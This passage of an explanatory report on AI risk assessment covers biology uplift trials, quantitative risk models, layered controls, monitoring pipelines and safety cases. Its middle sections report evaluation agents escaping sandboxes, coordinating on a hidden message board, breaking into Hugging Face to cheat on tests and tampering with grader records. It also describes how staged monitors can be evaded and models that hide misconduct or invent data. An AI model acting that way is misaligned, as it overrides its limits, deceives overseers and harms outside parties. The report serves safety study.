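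Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions are false but say that a developer can make all of them conservative, meaning that any error should overstate the risk. The developer can do this most easily for the number of requests per day, by choosing a high figure. The number of attempts is harder, because a capable assistant may lead people to try who would not have tried without it. If 150 people a year made attempts once the assistant was available, instead of 100, the example would give 0.57 successes a year with safeguards, and the assistant would add 0.44 rather than 0.25.

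The assumption about requests could also understate the risk. A novice who can't get one answer from the assistant may look it up elsewhere and use the assistant for everything else, which would make the real delay shorter. If the attempts aren't independent, the expected number of successes doesn't change as long as each attempt's chance stays the same, but several are more likely to succeed in the same year, for instance after somebody publishes a method that works for everyone.

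### Measuring what a model adds

The largest gap in a red-team report is usually the lack of information about what people could do without the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) observes that red-team exercises tend to stop as soon as harmful text appears. The exercises rarely establish whether anyone could act on the text or could have done just as well with a search engine.

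Vaccaro and colleagues recommend experiments with at least three conditions. Some participants work without AI but with ordinary tools such as web search, others work with the model, and the model also attempts the task alone. The last condition shows whether people contribute anything or just pass on the model's answer. The tasks have to be safe substitutes for harmful ones, so researchers also need evidence that performance on the substitutes predicts performance on the harmful ones.

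Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as a ratio, dividing people's performance with the model by their performance without it. The ratio is easy to compare across tasks, but it can mislead about risk. In the invented example, an unprotected assistant raises the chance that a one-month attempt succeeds from zero to 0.1%. The ratio is infinite, which they would treat as a warning that calls for the closest scrutiny, yet these attempts add only 0.06 successes a year. Year-long attempts have a ratio of just four but add 0.30 successes a year.

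Other organisations use "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts a RAND paper, which counts any improvement in human performance, with the UK institute's focus on harmful tasks. OpenAI has used the word for one model's improvement over another, with no human involved. A reader who finds "low uplift" in a company's report should check which meaning is intended.

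#### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, held in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 used only the internet, and the other 77 also used the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so this trial comes closest to testing the unprotected assistant in Clymer and colleagues' calculation.

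Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received objectives but no instructions, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%).

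The success rate with the models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but with only nine successes in total, the 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers also pooled all five tasks in an analysis they added afterwards, which suggests that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A small benefit therefore seems more likely than none, although this evidence is weaker than a clear result on the main measure.

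Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a fivefold effect as an example of the smallest effect that should worry a safety researcher. The trial is informative by that standard, because even the top of its range is well below five. It is less informative for the risk calculation. The ten year-long attempts in the invented example produce 0.10 successes without AI, and applying the trial's range of 0.24 to 2.62 gives between 0.02 and 0.26 successes with AI.

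The result also depends on who took part and which models they used. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and about 40% of participants with AI access never showed a model a photograph of their work. More skilful users might have got more help. The organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Developers have since released several generations of stronger models, and Hong and colleagues caution against using the trial as a worst-case estimate.

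#### Why another study found a fourfold effect

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with models of roughly the same age. Novices answered difficult biology questions and solved problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four test sets with expert scores, novices with AI outscored experts who had only the internet.

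The study was small, with one group of ten people and another of 47, and the ten alternated between working with and without AI instead of being randomly assigned. Even so, chance probably doesn't explain a gap this large. A more plausible explanation is that answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. A developer who took the fourfold figure as the uplift for a physical attack would probably overstate the risk from those models.

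Zhang and colleagues also tested the models alone, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, and the models often did better than the novices using them. The novices were evidently not using the models as effectively as they could, so the measured uplift could grow as people learn to use them, even if the models stay the same.

#### Problems with the trials themselves

People who work without AI are becoming difficult to find. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, warns that search engines now include AI answers and that participants in the comparison group can use a chatbot at home. Either would make the model look less helpful than it is. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the study's devices, but four of the 76 people in the internet group later admitted to using some. Excluding these four did not change any of the conclusions.

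Researchers also disagree about how strict the statistics should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance level of 0.005, a tenth of the usual 0.05, before anyone claims a new effect. Vaccaro and colleagues would keep 0.05 but require a 95% chance of detecting an effect large enough to matter, since missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. Their priority makes more sense for a decision about release. They also want researchers who find no significant difference to test whether the effect is small enough to ignore, rather than treat that result as proof of safety.

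*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), by contrast, concludes after a trial run with volunteers that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes what people do, rather than aim for statistical power. The researchers argue that regulators don't currently use such studies to make a single yes-or-no decision. Hong and colleagues' record of each step partly supports this view, since it showed progress that the completion rates didn't show. But a developer deciding whether to release a model faces a yes-or-no decision, and a description alone can't provide the chance of success needed for the risk calculation.

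Large trials take months, and new models appear faster than that. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting a new model's uplift from its scores on standard benchmarks and saving human trials for spot checks and worrying cases. This could work where the benchmark resembles the harmful task, but the contrast between the two biology studies is a reason for caution about laboratory work.

### Do the numbers give false precision?

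One objection is that most of the inputs are opinions. Nobody has counted how many novices attempt mass harm each year, but an estimate such as 0.25 may look like a measurement in a company's report. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

The laboratory trial gives some idea of how wrong experts can be. A panel of specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The prediction was nearly twice the actual rate for the internet group and about five times the actual rate for the AI group. These errors would have made a developer too cautious, but another panel could also err in the other direction.

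SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has tested the approach on cybercrime, where more data exists. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Unlike Clymer and colleagues, they let AI change the number of attackers, how often each one tries and the damage done, as well as the chance of success. No single factor drove the increase in risk across the nine models, which is a further reason to doubt that an AI assistant raises risk only by saving time.

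Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for the ransomware risk model. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. In the invented example, the quantities are also the inputs whose errors pass directly into the answer. For the other risk models, the researchers used language models in place of human experts. For ransomware, where they had estimates from both, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times as high as the language models' estimate.

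The calculation can also produce results that are artifacts of the method. In two of the nine models, current AI appeared to reduce the risk. Murray and colleagues think this happened partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which lowered the average. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

They still think the figures should be published, because critics can then see which estimate to dispute. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adds that a prediction in words is hard to prove wrong. Two reviewers may agree that a model "significantly" increases risk when one means a 10% increase and the other a tenfold one. Any decision to release the model depends on some view of how many people would misuse it and how far they would get, and leaving out the numbers doesn't make that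 view better informed.

This reply is convincing about disagreements between experts but less so about learning from experience. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in ransomware damage and the damage stays the same, people will notice the error. Estimates of rare disasters don't get corrected this way. In the invented example, a year without a successful attack is about 68% likely if the safeguards work as estimated and 47% likely if they do nothing. One quiet year is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards work, and even several might not be enough to show it.

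Quantifying risk also helps only with the uncertainties that analysts include. Murray and colleagues mention the possibility that testers failed to draw out a model's full ability, or that the model deliberately underperformed. They would expect this possibility to outweigh every other input if it were added to the calculations, because it would affect all the estimates at once.

A developer can still use the calculation by considering the range of answers, not just the central one. If the number of attempts could be ten times higher or lower than the experts think, the assistant in the example adds between 0.025 and 2.5 successes a year. A limit of 0.3 falls inside that range, so the calculation can't justify a release on its own, but this error alone couldn't push the estimate above a limit of 5. Comparisons between safeguards are less sensitive to the error. Lengthening the delay from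 two months to four would cut the added risk by a little over a quarter regardless of the number of attempts, as long as the mix of short and long attempts stays the same.

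## What do monitoring and system-level controls add?

Much of the delay in Clymer and colleagues' calculation comes from measures that work only while people are using the assistant, such as account bans and daily filter updates. A red team can test these measures in advance, but someone has to keep them running afterwards.

A control can prevent a harmful action, detect it or limit its consequences. In the shop, accounting software prevents double payments by rejecting a second refund for the same return. The running count of refunds detects customers who claim unusually often. The £50 cap limits the loss from each mistake. A two-day hold on payments would also limit losses, because a clerk could cancel a wrong payment before the money left. OpenAI divides its safeguards along similar lines, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.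 Security measures restrict what a model can reach, monitoring helps staff notice trouble and respond, and alignment training makes the model less likely to try something harmful.

A red team that finished testing in October, before release, cannot block an honest customer's second claim on a Saturday in December, notice the payment or get the money back. Its findings can give the shop a reason to add a control, and its tests can show whether that control worked on the test copy.

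Controls also fail, so each one needs its own test. The cap might limit each refund but not a customer's total. The duplicate check might stop working after the warehouse changes its numbering. Even rules that ordinary software enforces, like those for the calendar agent, fail if some actions bypass the software. An alert might go to an inbox that nobody reads at weekends. The shop could test this by planting a suspicious refund on a Saturday night and timing how long it takes somebody to cancel it.

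### The arithmetic of layers

Developers usually combine several controls, hoping that one will catch what another misses. If three controls each miss 10% of harmful actions and their failures are independent, all three miss 0.1% (10% × 10% × 10%), or 1 harmful action in 1,000.

Now suppose that 500 of 10,000 harmful actions get past all three layers because they share a weakness. Each layer still misses 1,000 in total, so it misses 500 of the other 9,500, or about 5.3%. Only one or two of those 9,500 will get past all three layers by chance. The total is about 501, or 5%, which is fifty times the estimate for independent layers.

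| Number of layers, each missing 10% | Missed by all if failures are independent | Missed by all if one case in twenty defeats every layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.001% |

A third or fourth layer adds almost nothing when the layers share a weakness. Reducing the shared failures would help far more. If only 1% of cases defeated every layer, three layers that each still missed 10% would together miss about 1.1%.

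Testing each layer separately cannot show whether the layers fail independently or share a weakness. If testers try 1,000 harmful actions against each layer, each will miss about 100 either way. If they send the same 1,000 actions through the combined system, about one should get through if the failures are independent, and about 50 if one in twenty defeats every layer. A shared weakness that common has a 95% chance of being exposed by 59 varied attempts. By the rule of three, confirming a combined failure rate as low as 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

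Hazard analysis can show the red team where to look. The analyst lists what each layer depends on and checks for anything the layers share. In the shop, the assistant's own check, the accounting software's duplicate check and the nightly audit might all use the warehouse's list of returns. When that list is out of date, all three approve the same double payment. The red team then knows to attack the whole system during the hours before the list is updated. The £50 cap doesn't depend on the list, so it would still limit the loss.

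These percentages also hold only if harmful actions arrive at random. An attacker who finds a shared weakness can use it every time and tell others about it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A group of AI agents did roughly that in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could attack computer systems. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in software. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work, because they would have hidden the models' full ability. To contain the agents, it ran them in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers with no direct internet connection.

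The sandboxes did have access to an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how agents found previously unknown weaknesses in the service. The agents used the service to leave messages for one another and, from 8 July, to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, might hold the answers to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its live systems, ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

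Nobody had instructed the agents to do this. They were trying to cheat on the test, apparently in large part because some of it was too hard. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' behaviour for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary of their findings, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox, used the message board. That count covers only 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had asked the researchers to examine.

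Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July OpenAI's security software flagged unusual activity inside the company's network, and on 20 July its investigators linked it to the break-in. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists OpenAI's ignorance of the attack among the main findings.

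OpenAI had assumed that an agent with no direct internet connection was isolated, which was true only as long as the package service did nothing but supply packages. The company had also treated each sandbox as separate, although all of them could reach the same service, so about 1,200 sandboxes shared one weakness. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents got out through the service attached to it. An analyst who mapped the connections between sandbox, service and internet would have had reason to ask what else the service could be made to do. This is easy to see in hindsight, and an analysis in June might not have found the answer.

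OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working, but did not run them on these evaluations. The reason for removing the filters hardly applies to monitors that only watch. When OpenAI later repeated the evaluation with the instructions and software from its public products, attacks on infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some preliminary experiments. A capability test without these protections therefore needs stronger containment than the finished product does.

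### Warnings that did not stop the run

OpenAI had received several warnings before the break-in. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and also found instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

On 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the package service. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and restarted the cyber evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents got back onto the internet by another route.

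In each of these cases, somebody detected part of the problem, but nobody permanently stopped the evaluations. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered, although another team had seen it in use in May. An STPA analyst would classify this as missing feedback, the same kind of fault that caused Google's quota outage.

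### Four stages of monitoring

In August OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and began to monitor far more of its research. It set a rule for the most serious alerts. If the staff on duty can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes the system that resulted, and NDTV Profit gives a detailed account of its stages:

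- Activation probes, which are small classifiers, look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to flag too much rather than too little, and also passes on a random 5% of what they don't flag.
- An AI reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools, looking for deception or unauthorised actions.
- If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs the sequence of events. It can read earlier transcripts and run code to examine the evidence.
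- For sensitive work, a further investigator compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

OpenAI's most advanced training runs and its internal coding agents skip the probes and go straight to the AI reviewer.

Each stage mostly examines what the previous one flagged, so a miss at any stage can end the inquiry. If three such stages each missed 10% of real problems independently, the chain would miss 27% of them (1 − 0.9³). Three layers like those in the table, with the same independent miss rates, would miss only 0.1%, because a harmful action has to get past every layer to cause harm. In return, the chain produces fewer false alarms and costs less, and the random sample catches some of what the probes miss.

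The stages could also share a weakness, since most of them rely on the same transcript. A model that kept its intentions out of its written reasoning might mislead both the reviewer and the investigator. Network logs are a more independent check because the model does not write them. In July some agents tried to tamper with their own records to fool the automated grader, but OpenAI found no case where this changed the logs its monitors see.

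### The September breach and the stop mechanism

On 20 September, soon after the new monitoring began, a research model in training got around its network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

These two figures, reported by Business Today and several other outlets, make the response look faster than it was. The run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, somebody shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. About nine-tenths of the time between the breach and the shutdown therefore came after the alert. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

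*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how Control Room works, a system OpenAI announced in November for stopping research jobs. Every job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. Once a person or a monitor orders a stop, the model stops producing output for the job within 35 seconds. The mechanism does not rely on the job's own code to obey, and it refuses all requests if Control Room breaks down.

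This is a sensible design, but the 35 seconds begin only when the order arrives, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out, so they don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. CIOL adds that the rest of the job may keep running without further output from the model. Anything the model has already started could therefore continue. In July, agents based on a different model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI has not published independent test results for Control Room, or figures on how often false alerts have caused it to stop a job.

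OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, combines these measures into four layers: alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. Models in training no longer have access to the live internet. The work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached it anyway, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The automatic stop should remove the confusion that delayed the shutdown in September.

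Once OpenAI's employees start using a model, they can give it access to the wider internet and the company's messages and code. Isolation then provides less protection, so OpenAI relies more on alignment and monitoring. Those two layers may not be independent. If a model has learned to conceal misconduct, its alignment training has failed, and the monitors may fail for the same reason.

*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the technical report, accepts that reasonable monitoring would have caught the July incident. However, it objects to OpenAI's description of such measures as "reducing misalignment", because a control can stop an agent from breaking into a website without making it any less inclined to try. Researchers also told Axios that, as agents become more capable, better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents (*AI's agent containment problem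 is getting harder*, 2026).

### Replaying a known incident

To test the new monitors, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given staff enough time to intervene. It presumably measured the 30 minutes from an escape on the night of 9 July, since its timeline shows other agents reaching the internet a day earlier.

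The result shows that the monitors can recognise this incident, but it is weak evidence about incidents that nobody has seen yet. When OpenAI reviewed its old training runs, it used hindsight to make its monitors better at spotting the kinds of behaviour that had occurred in July. If the monitors in the replay benefited from the same work, they had already been improved for the behaviour they were tested on, and passing the test doesn't show whether they can detect other kinds of misconduct.

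Even if the replay were a fair sample of future incidents, it would be a single trial. By the formula for clean results, one success is compatible with a miss rate of up to 95%. The replay also ends at the alert, so it can't show whether anyone would have acted on it, and the on-call staff's advice on 27 June is a reason to doubt that they would have. The figures are the company's own, and Diario TI's *OpenAI* notes that nobody has published an independent validation.

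The September breach is better evidence because it happened live and was new to the monitors. But it is only one case, and it is on record because the monitors caught it. A breach they missed would not appear in any of OpenAI's figures unless someone else found it, as Hugging Face did in July.

OpenAI also tests the monitors with simulated attacks, audits of current activity and red teaming. Testers who choose their own methods can find weaknesses that a replay would miss. РБК-Украина's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри* reports that analysts from Redwood Research and METR, which both study AI risk, spent three weeks testing the company's safety systems and found several weaknesses. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess the monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning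 run, but the results are not yet available.

### Evidence from real use

Monitoring also shows what happens after release, which no earlier test can measure directly, so OpenAI wants to follow pre-release tests with a limited, monitored release that it can pause or reverse. Some failures appear only in the full variety of real requests. OpenAI has tried to find these by having a model look for signs in users' reactions that something went wrong, including signs the users had not noticed.

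Real use can tighten an estimate quickly. The shop's 520 clean test requests gave an upper limit of one wrong payment in 174. If the assistant then handles 40,000 real refunds in a month and the shop's monitoring, which catches nine wrong payments in ten, finds none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one in 12,000. If the monitoring instead finds 300 wrong payments, the tests were misleading and the shop should find out why. Both conclusions apply only to the version, customers and season the shop observed. Learning from real use is also unacceptable when the harm is too serious to allow even once.

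For such harms, near misses are more useful. A near miss occurs when a system enters a hazardous state but no loss follows, usually because another control worked or conditions were favourable. If the accounting software blocks 30 double payments in a month, the shop loses nothing but learns that the assistant's own check fails about once a day. If the software also misses one duplicate in 50, the shop should expect a real double payment about every seven weeks, and it can act before the first one. OpenAI had a near miss of this kind when agents got online in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in.

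Published near misses are harder to interpret. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* describes six more cases of misconduct in training and testing, including a model that used somebody else's access key without permission and then invented earnings figures. OpenAI warned that these were examples and not a measure of how often such misconduct happens. They therefore give no baseline for comparing later versions, except in one case where OpenAI reported a rate. It found that roughly 2% of GPT-5.6 Sol's internal summaries contained notes telling its future self to hide mistakes and invent missing data.

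Monitoring can also check how well tests predict behavior in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* compares how often models obeyed warnings in tests and in real use. Models that often reasoned about how they were being graded obeyed more often in real use than in similar tests, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were useful for ranking models. But they did not reliably estimate how often a model would misbehave, which is the figure used in risk calculations.

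### False alarms, blind spots, cost and delay

Serious misconduct is rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose ten in a million agent sessions involve a serious breach, and a monitor catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions. It will raise nine true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Staff would need more than 800 hours to check them all at five minutes each. A second monitor with the same error rates would cut the false alarms to about 100, but it would probably also dismiss one of the nine real breaches. Reducing false alarms to save staff time usually means missing more real problems.

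Cost is another reason for working in stages. *AI safety at the frontier*, a monthly review of research, explains that checking every request with a second model as capable as the first could double running costs. Probes add almost no cost because they reuse calculations the model has already made. The review's January 2026 issue describes work in which a combination of probes and a stronger classifier reduced the cost and the error rate. In August OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered.

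OpenAI's random 5% sample is a good way to discover repeated misconduct that the probes miss, but a poor way to catch a single disastrous act. A single missed event has only a 5% chance of further review. If the probes miss the same kind of misconduct 59 times, the chance that at least one instance reaches the reviewer rises to 95%.

Monitoring may even teach models to hide misconduct. OpenAI has seen agents keep cheating without mentioning it in their written reasoning. If training penalised every attempt that a monitor flagged, models could learn to evade the monitor rather than stop cheating. OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training example, but this lets an agent that has fooled the grader keep its reward for cheating. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models' thoughts to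 become harder to monitor over time.

OpenAI sees less of what agents do outside the company because, for privacy and technical reasons, its monitoring of customers' agents does not routinely send flagged cases to its own staff. Where the system can intervene, it pauses the conversation and asks the user to review it. In an earlier version, which OpenAI described in July, the user could then let the agent continue if the alarm was false. This arrangement is reasonable when an agent exceeds its instructions, but it does not protect against a user who wants to cause harm, so misuse needs other safeguards.

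OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces, allows them another 30 to rule out a false alarm, and needs up to 35 seconds to stop the model. An incident could run for about an hour even if everyone met their targets. Stopping the agents within an hour would have been soon enough in July, when they took days to reach Hugging Face. But the calendar agent's email about a private appointment reaches Bob within seconds, so only a control that stops the agent from sending it can protect the user's secret.

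## How do the findings fit together in a safety case?

A company about to release a system like the calendar agent may have a hazard list, a set of enforced rules, red-team reports and a monitoring plan. In a safety case, the company has to state what these show together, so that a reviewer can check that conclusion.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a top claim, which needs to specify the version of the system, its users and tasks, the setting, and how long the claim applies. Without this scope, nobody could tell what evidence would support the claim or when it had stopped being true.

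The top claim rests on sub-claims. According to the Health Foundation's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare*, a review of six safety-critical industries, the core sub-claims are typically that the developer has identified all the risks, put suitable controls in place, and set up a way to monitor whether the controls work. Feakins and colleagues add the residual risk, which remains after the controls are applied. A nuclear plant always carries some risk of a radioactive leak, so a "risk owner" must either accept that risk or pay to reduce it further. In British practice, the owner may stop when a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

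In a safety case, an argument explains why the evidence supports each claim. Engineers often draw it in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a type of diagram that leads from the top claim down to references to test results and other data. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published template for AI in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. Without that argument, a reader can't tell why the developer's tests would have exposed the risk.

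A good case also records the doubts that could defeat each claim and who has to resolve them. Otherwise every reviewer has to find the same weaknesses again. The table shows what four kinds of evidence can and cannot establish about each sub-claim.

| Sub-claim | Red teaming | Hazard analysis | Risk estimate | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer has identified the hazards | Can add hazards nobody listed, but cannot show that the list is complete | Main support, but only for the system as the analysts drew it | No support, because it takes the list as given | Can reveal a missed hazard once the system is in use |
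| The safeguards work | Main support, for the version and attacks tested | Shows which safeguards the system needs, but not that they work | No support, because it relies on test results | Shows failures in real use, if it can detect them |
| The residual risk is acceptable | Supplies figures such as the time an attack takes, but not the number of attackers | Describes the possible losses, but not their probability | Main support, but people must decide what is acceptable | Can check the estimate for common harms, but too slowly for rare ones |
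| The system stays safe in use | Only if the developer repeats it | Lists the assumptions that someone must watch | Only if the developer updates it | Main support, if someone acts on the alerts |

The table has no column for system-level controls because a control is not evidence, though a test of it can be. The table also shows only how evidence supports the sub-claims. A successful attack can overturn any of the four, but a red-team exercise that finds no successful attack mostly supports the claim that the safeguards work.

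### A case that rests on one clean result

Suppose a firm wants to give the calendar agent to its 200 employees. Its red team takes a test copy and makes 300 requests in which a private appointment clashes with a meeting. No email reveals an appointment. The firm then writes a safety case with one claim, that the agent is acceptably safe, and one piece of evidence, the 300 clean requests. To get from the evidence to the claim, a reader has to accept five steps:

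1. The agent seldom reveals an appointment in requests like these. This step holds, although the true rate could still be as high as 1%.
2. It seldom does so in real use. This fails if the live calendar service sends notices of its own and the test copy did not.
3. It seldom causes any other loss. The argument breaks completely here, because nobody tested whether the agent might delete a client's meeting.
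4. The remaining risk is acceptable. Nobody has said how many leaks the firm or its employees would accept.
5. All of this will still be true next year. The first update to the model could make it false.

Another 3,000 requests of the same kind would tighten the 1% limit and leave the other four steps as weak as before.

### The same agent with a fuller case

A better top claim would be that version 3 of the agent is acceptably safe for moving internal meetings for these 200 employees, with the current calendar and email services, until the firm changes any of these. The case below is also invented. It starts from the losses that Doshi and colleagues derived for users and attendees, and adds a rule about important meetings, which their two requirements did not cover.

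| Sub-claim | Main evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The analysts have found the ways the agent could cause a serious loss | The four STPA questions for every command, and a second analyst's separate list | The diagram may lack a route by which information reaches other people |
| The agent emails private details only to people entitled to see them | Software that checks every email, the 300 clean requests, and tests with missing or wrong privacy labels | A group address may include people the software doesn't know about |
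| Attendees hear about changes in time | A rule that an email must follow every change, and tests in which the email service fails | An attendee may not read the email |
| The agent never deletes or moves an important meeting without permission | A required confirmation, and tests that try to avoid it | Users may approve without reading |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | An estimate of leaks and missed meetings per year, and a signed decision by the firm's privacy officer | Staff may start using the agent for clients |
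| The firm will notice if something changes | A weekly sample of emails, and a planted leak to see whether anyone responds | Employees may not report an embarrassing leak |

The firm argues that if the analysts have found the serious hazards, and an effective rule deals with each, harm can come only from a rule that fails or a hazard they missed. The risk estimate covers the failures the firm expects, and monitoring should reveal those it does not. The 300 clean requests are still in the case, but they now support only the claim about emails. Each of the other rules has tests designed to break it.

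The claim about hazards matters most. If it is false, all the rules can work perfectly and the agent can still cause harm.

### Following one finding through the case

A month before release, a tester finds a leak. The agent's email to Bob is harmless, but the agent has also written the reason for the change in the meeting's description, which Bob can read in his calendar.

The firm first records the version, the request, what Bob could see, and whether the tester can reproduce the result. It also marks the privacy claim as unsupported and holds the release, because the person who signs the safety case may never see a finding recorded only in a separate bug tracker.

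Next, the analysts ask which hazard or assumption the finding belongs to. The hazard, private information reaching someone who isn't entitled to it, is already on their list. But they had assumed that the agent can tell other people things only by email, and that assumption failed. Doshi and colleagues' requirement for emails allows an email to include essential details, and it counts an event's description as one of them. The same sentence could therefore have reached Bob by email, unless the software recognised that it came from the private appointment.

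The analysts then look for other failures of the same kind by asking where else the agent can write something that other people can read. They find event titles, locations, attached files and replies to invitations. They add each route to their diagram and repeat the four STPA questions for it.

The firm could now either apply the privacy check everywhere the agent can write, or remove the agent's permission to write anything except times and standard phrases. Removing the permission is simpler and easier to verify, but users lose a feature.

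In the retest, the testers repeat the original request and then try the other routes. People who haven't seen the repair write some of the new tests, and the firm also checks that the agent can still move a meeting. The firm revises the claim only after these checks, extending it from emails to everything the agent writes. The earlier 300 requests are still evidence, but only about emails. Monitoring must also sample event descriptions. The doubt about whether the analysts missed any routes stays in the case, and it deserves more weight now that they have missed one.

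Suppose the firm had instead added a filter that blocks the word "clinic" in event descriptions. The reported example would then pass a retest whether or not the firm had repaired anything else, so the retest would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and provide no evidence about the wider class of leaks. The privacy claim would still depend on a false assumption, and the next leak might contain the word "physiotherapy". The record would also show the finding as closed, so people would be less likely to look again.

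OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a real case that followed much of this route. The company let some employees use a model trained for long tasks and saw failures that its pre-release tests had not covered. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions without permission, and added a monitor that follows a whole session. It then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access.

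This was much better than blocking only the reported examples, although a replay of known cases is weak evidence about new ones. The search for the wider class of failures may also have stopped too soon. OpenAI published the post on 20 July, the day its investigators traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents. Those agents were also working persistently at difficult tasks, but in cyber evaluations that ran without the company's monitors. With hindsight, the earlier failures were a reason to check where else OpenAI was running persistent models.

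### When testing can carry most of the argument

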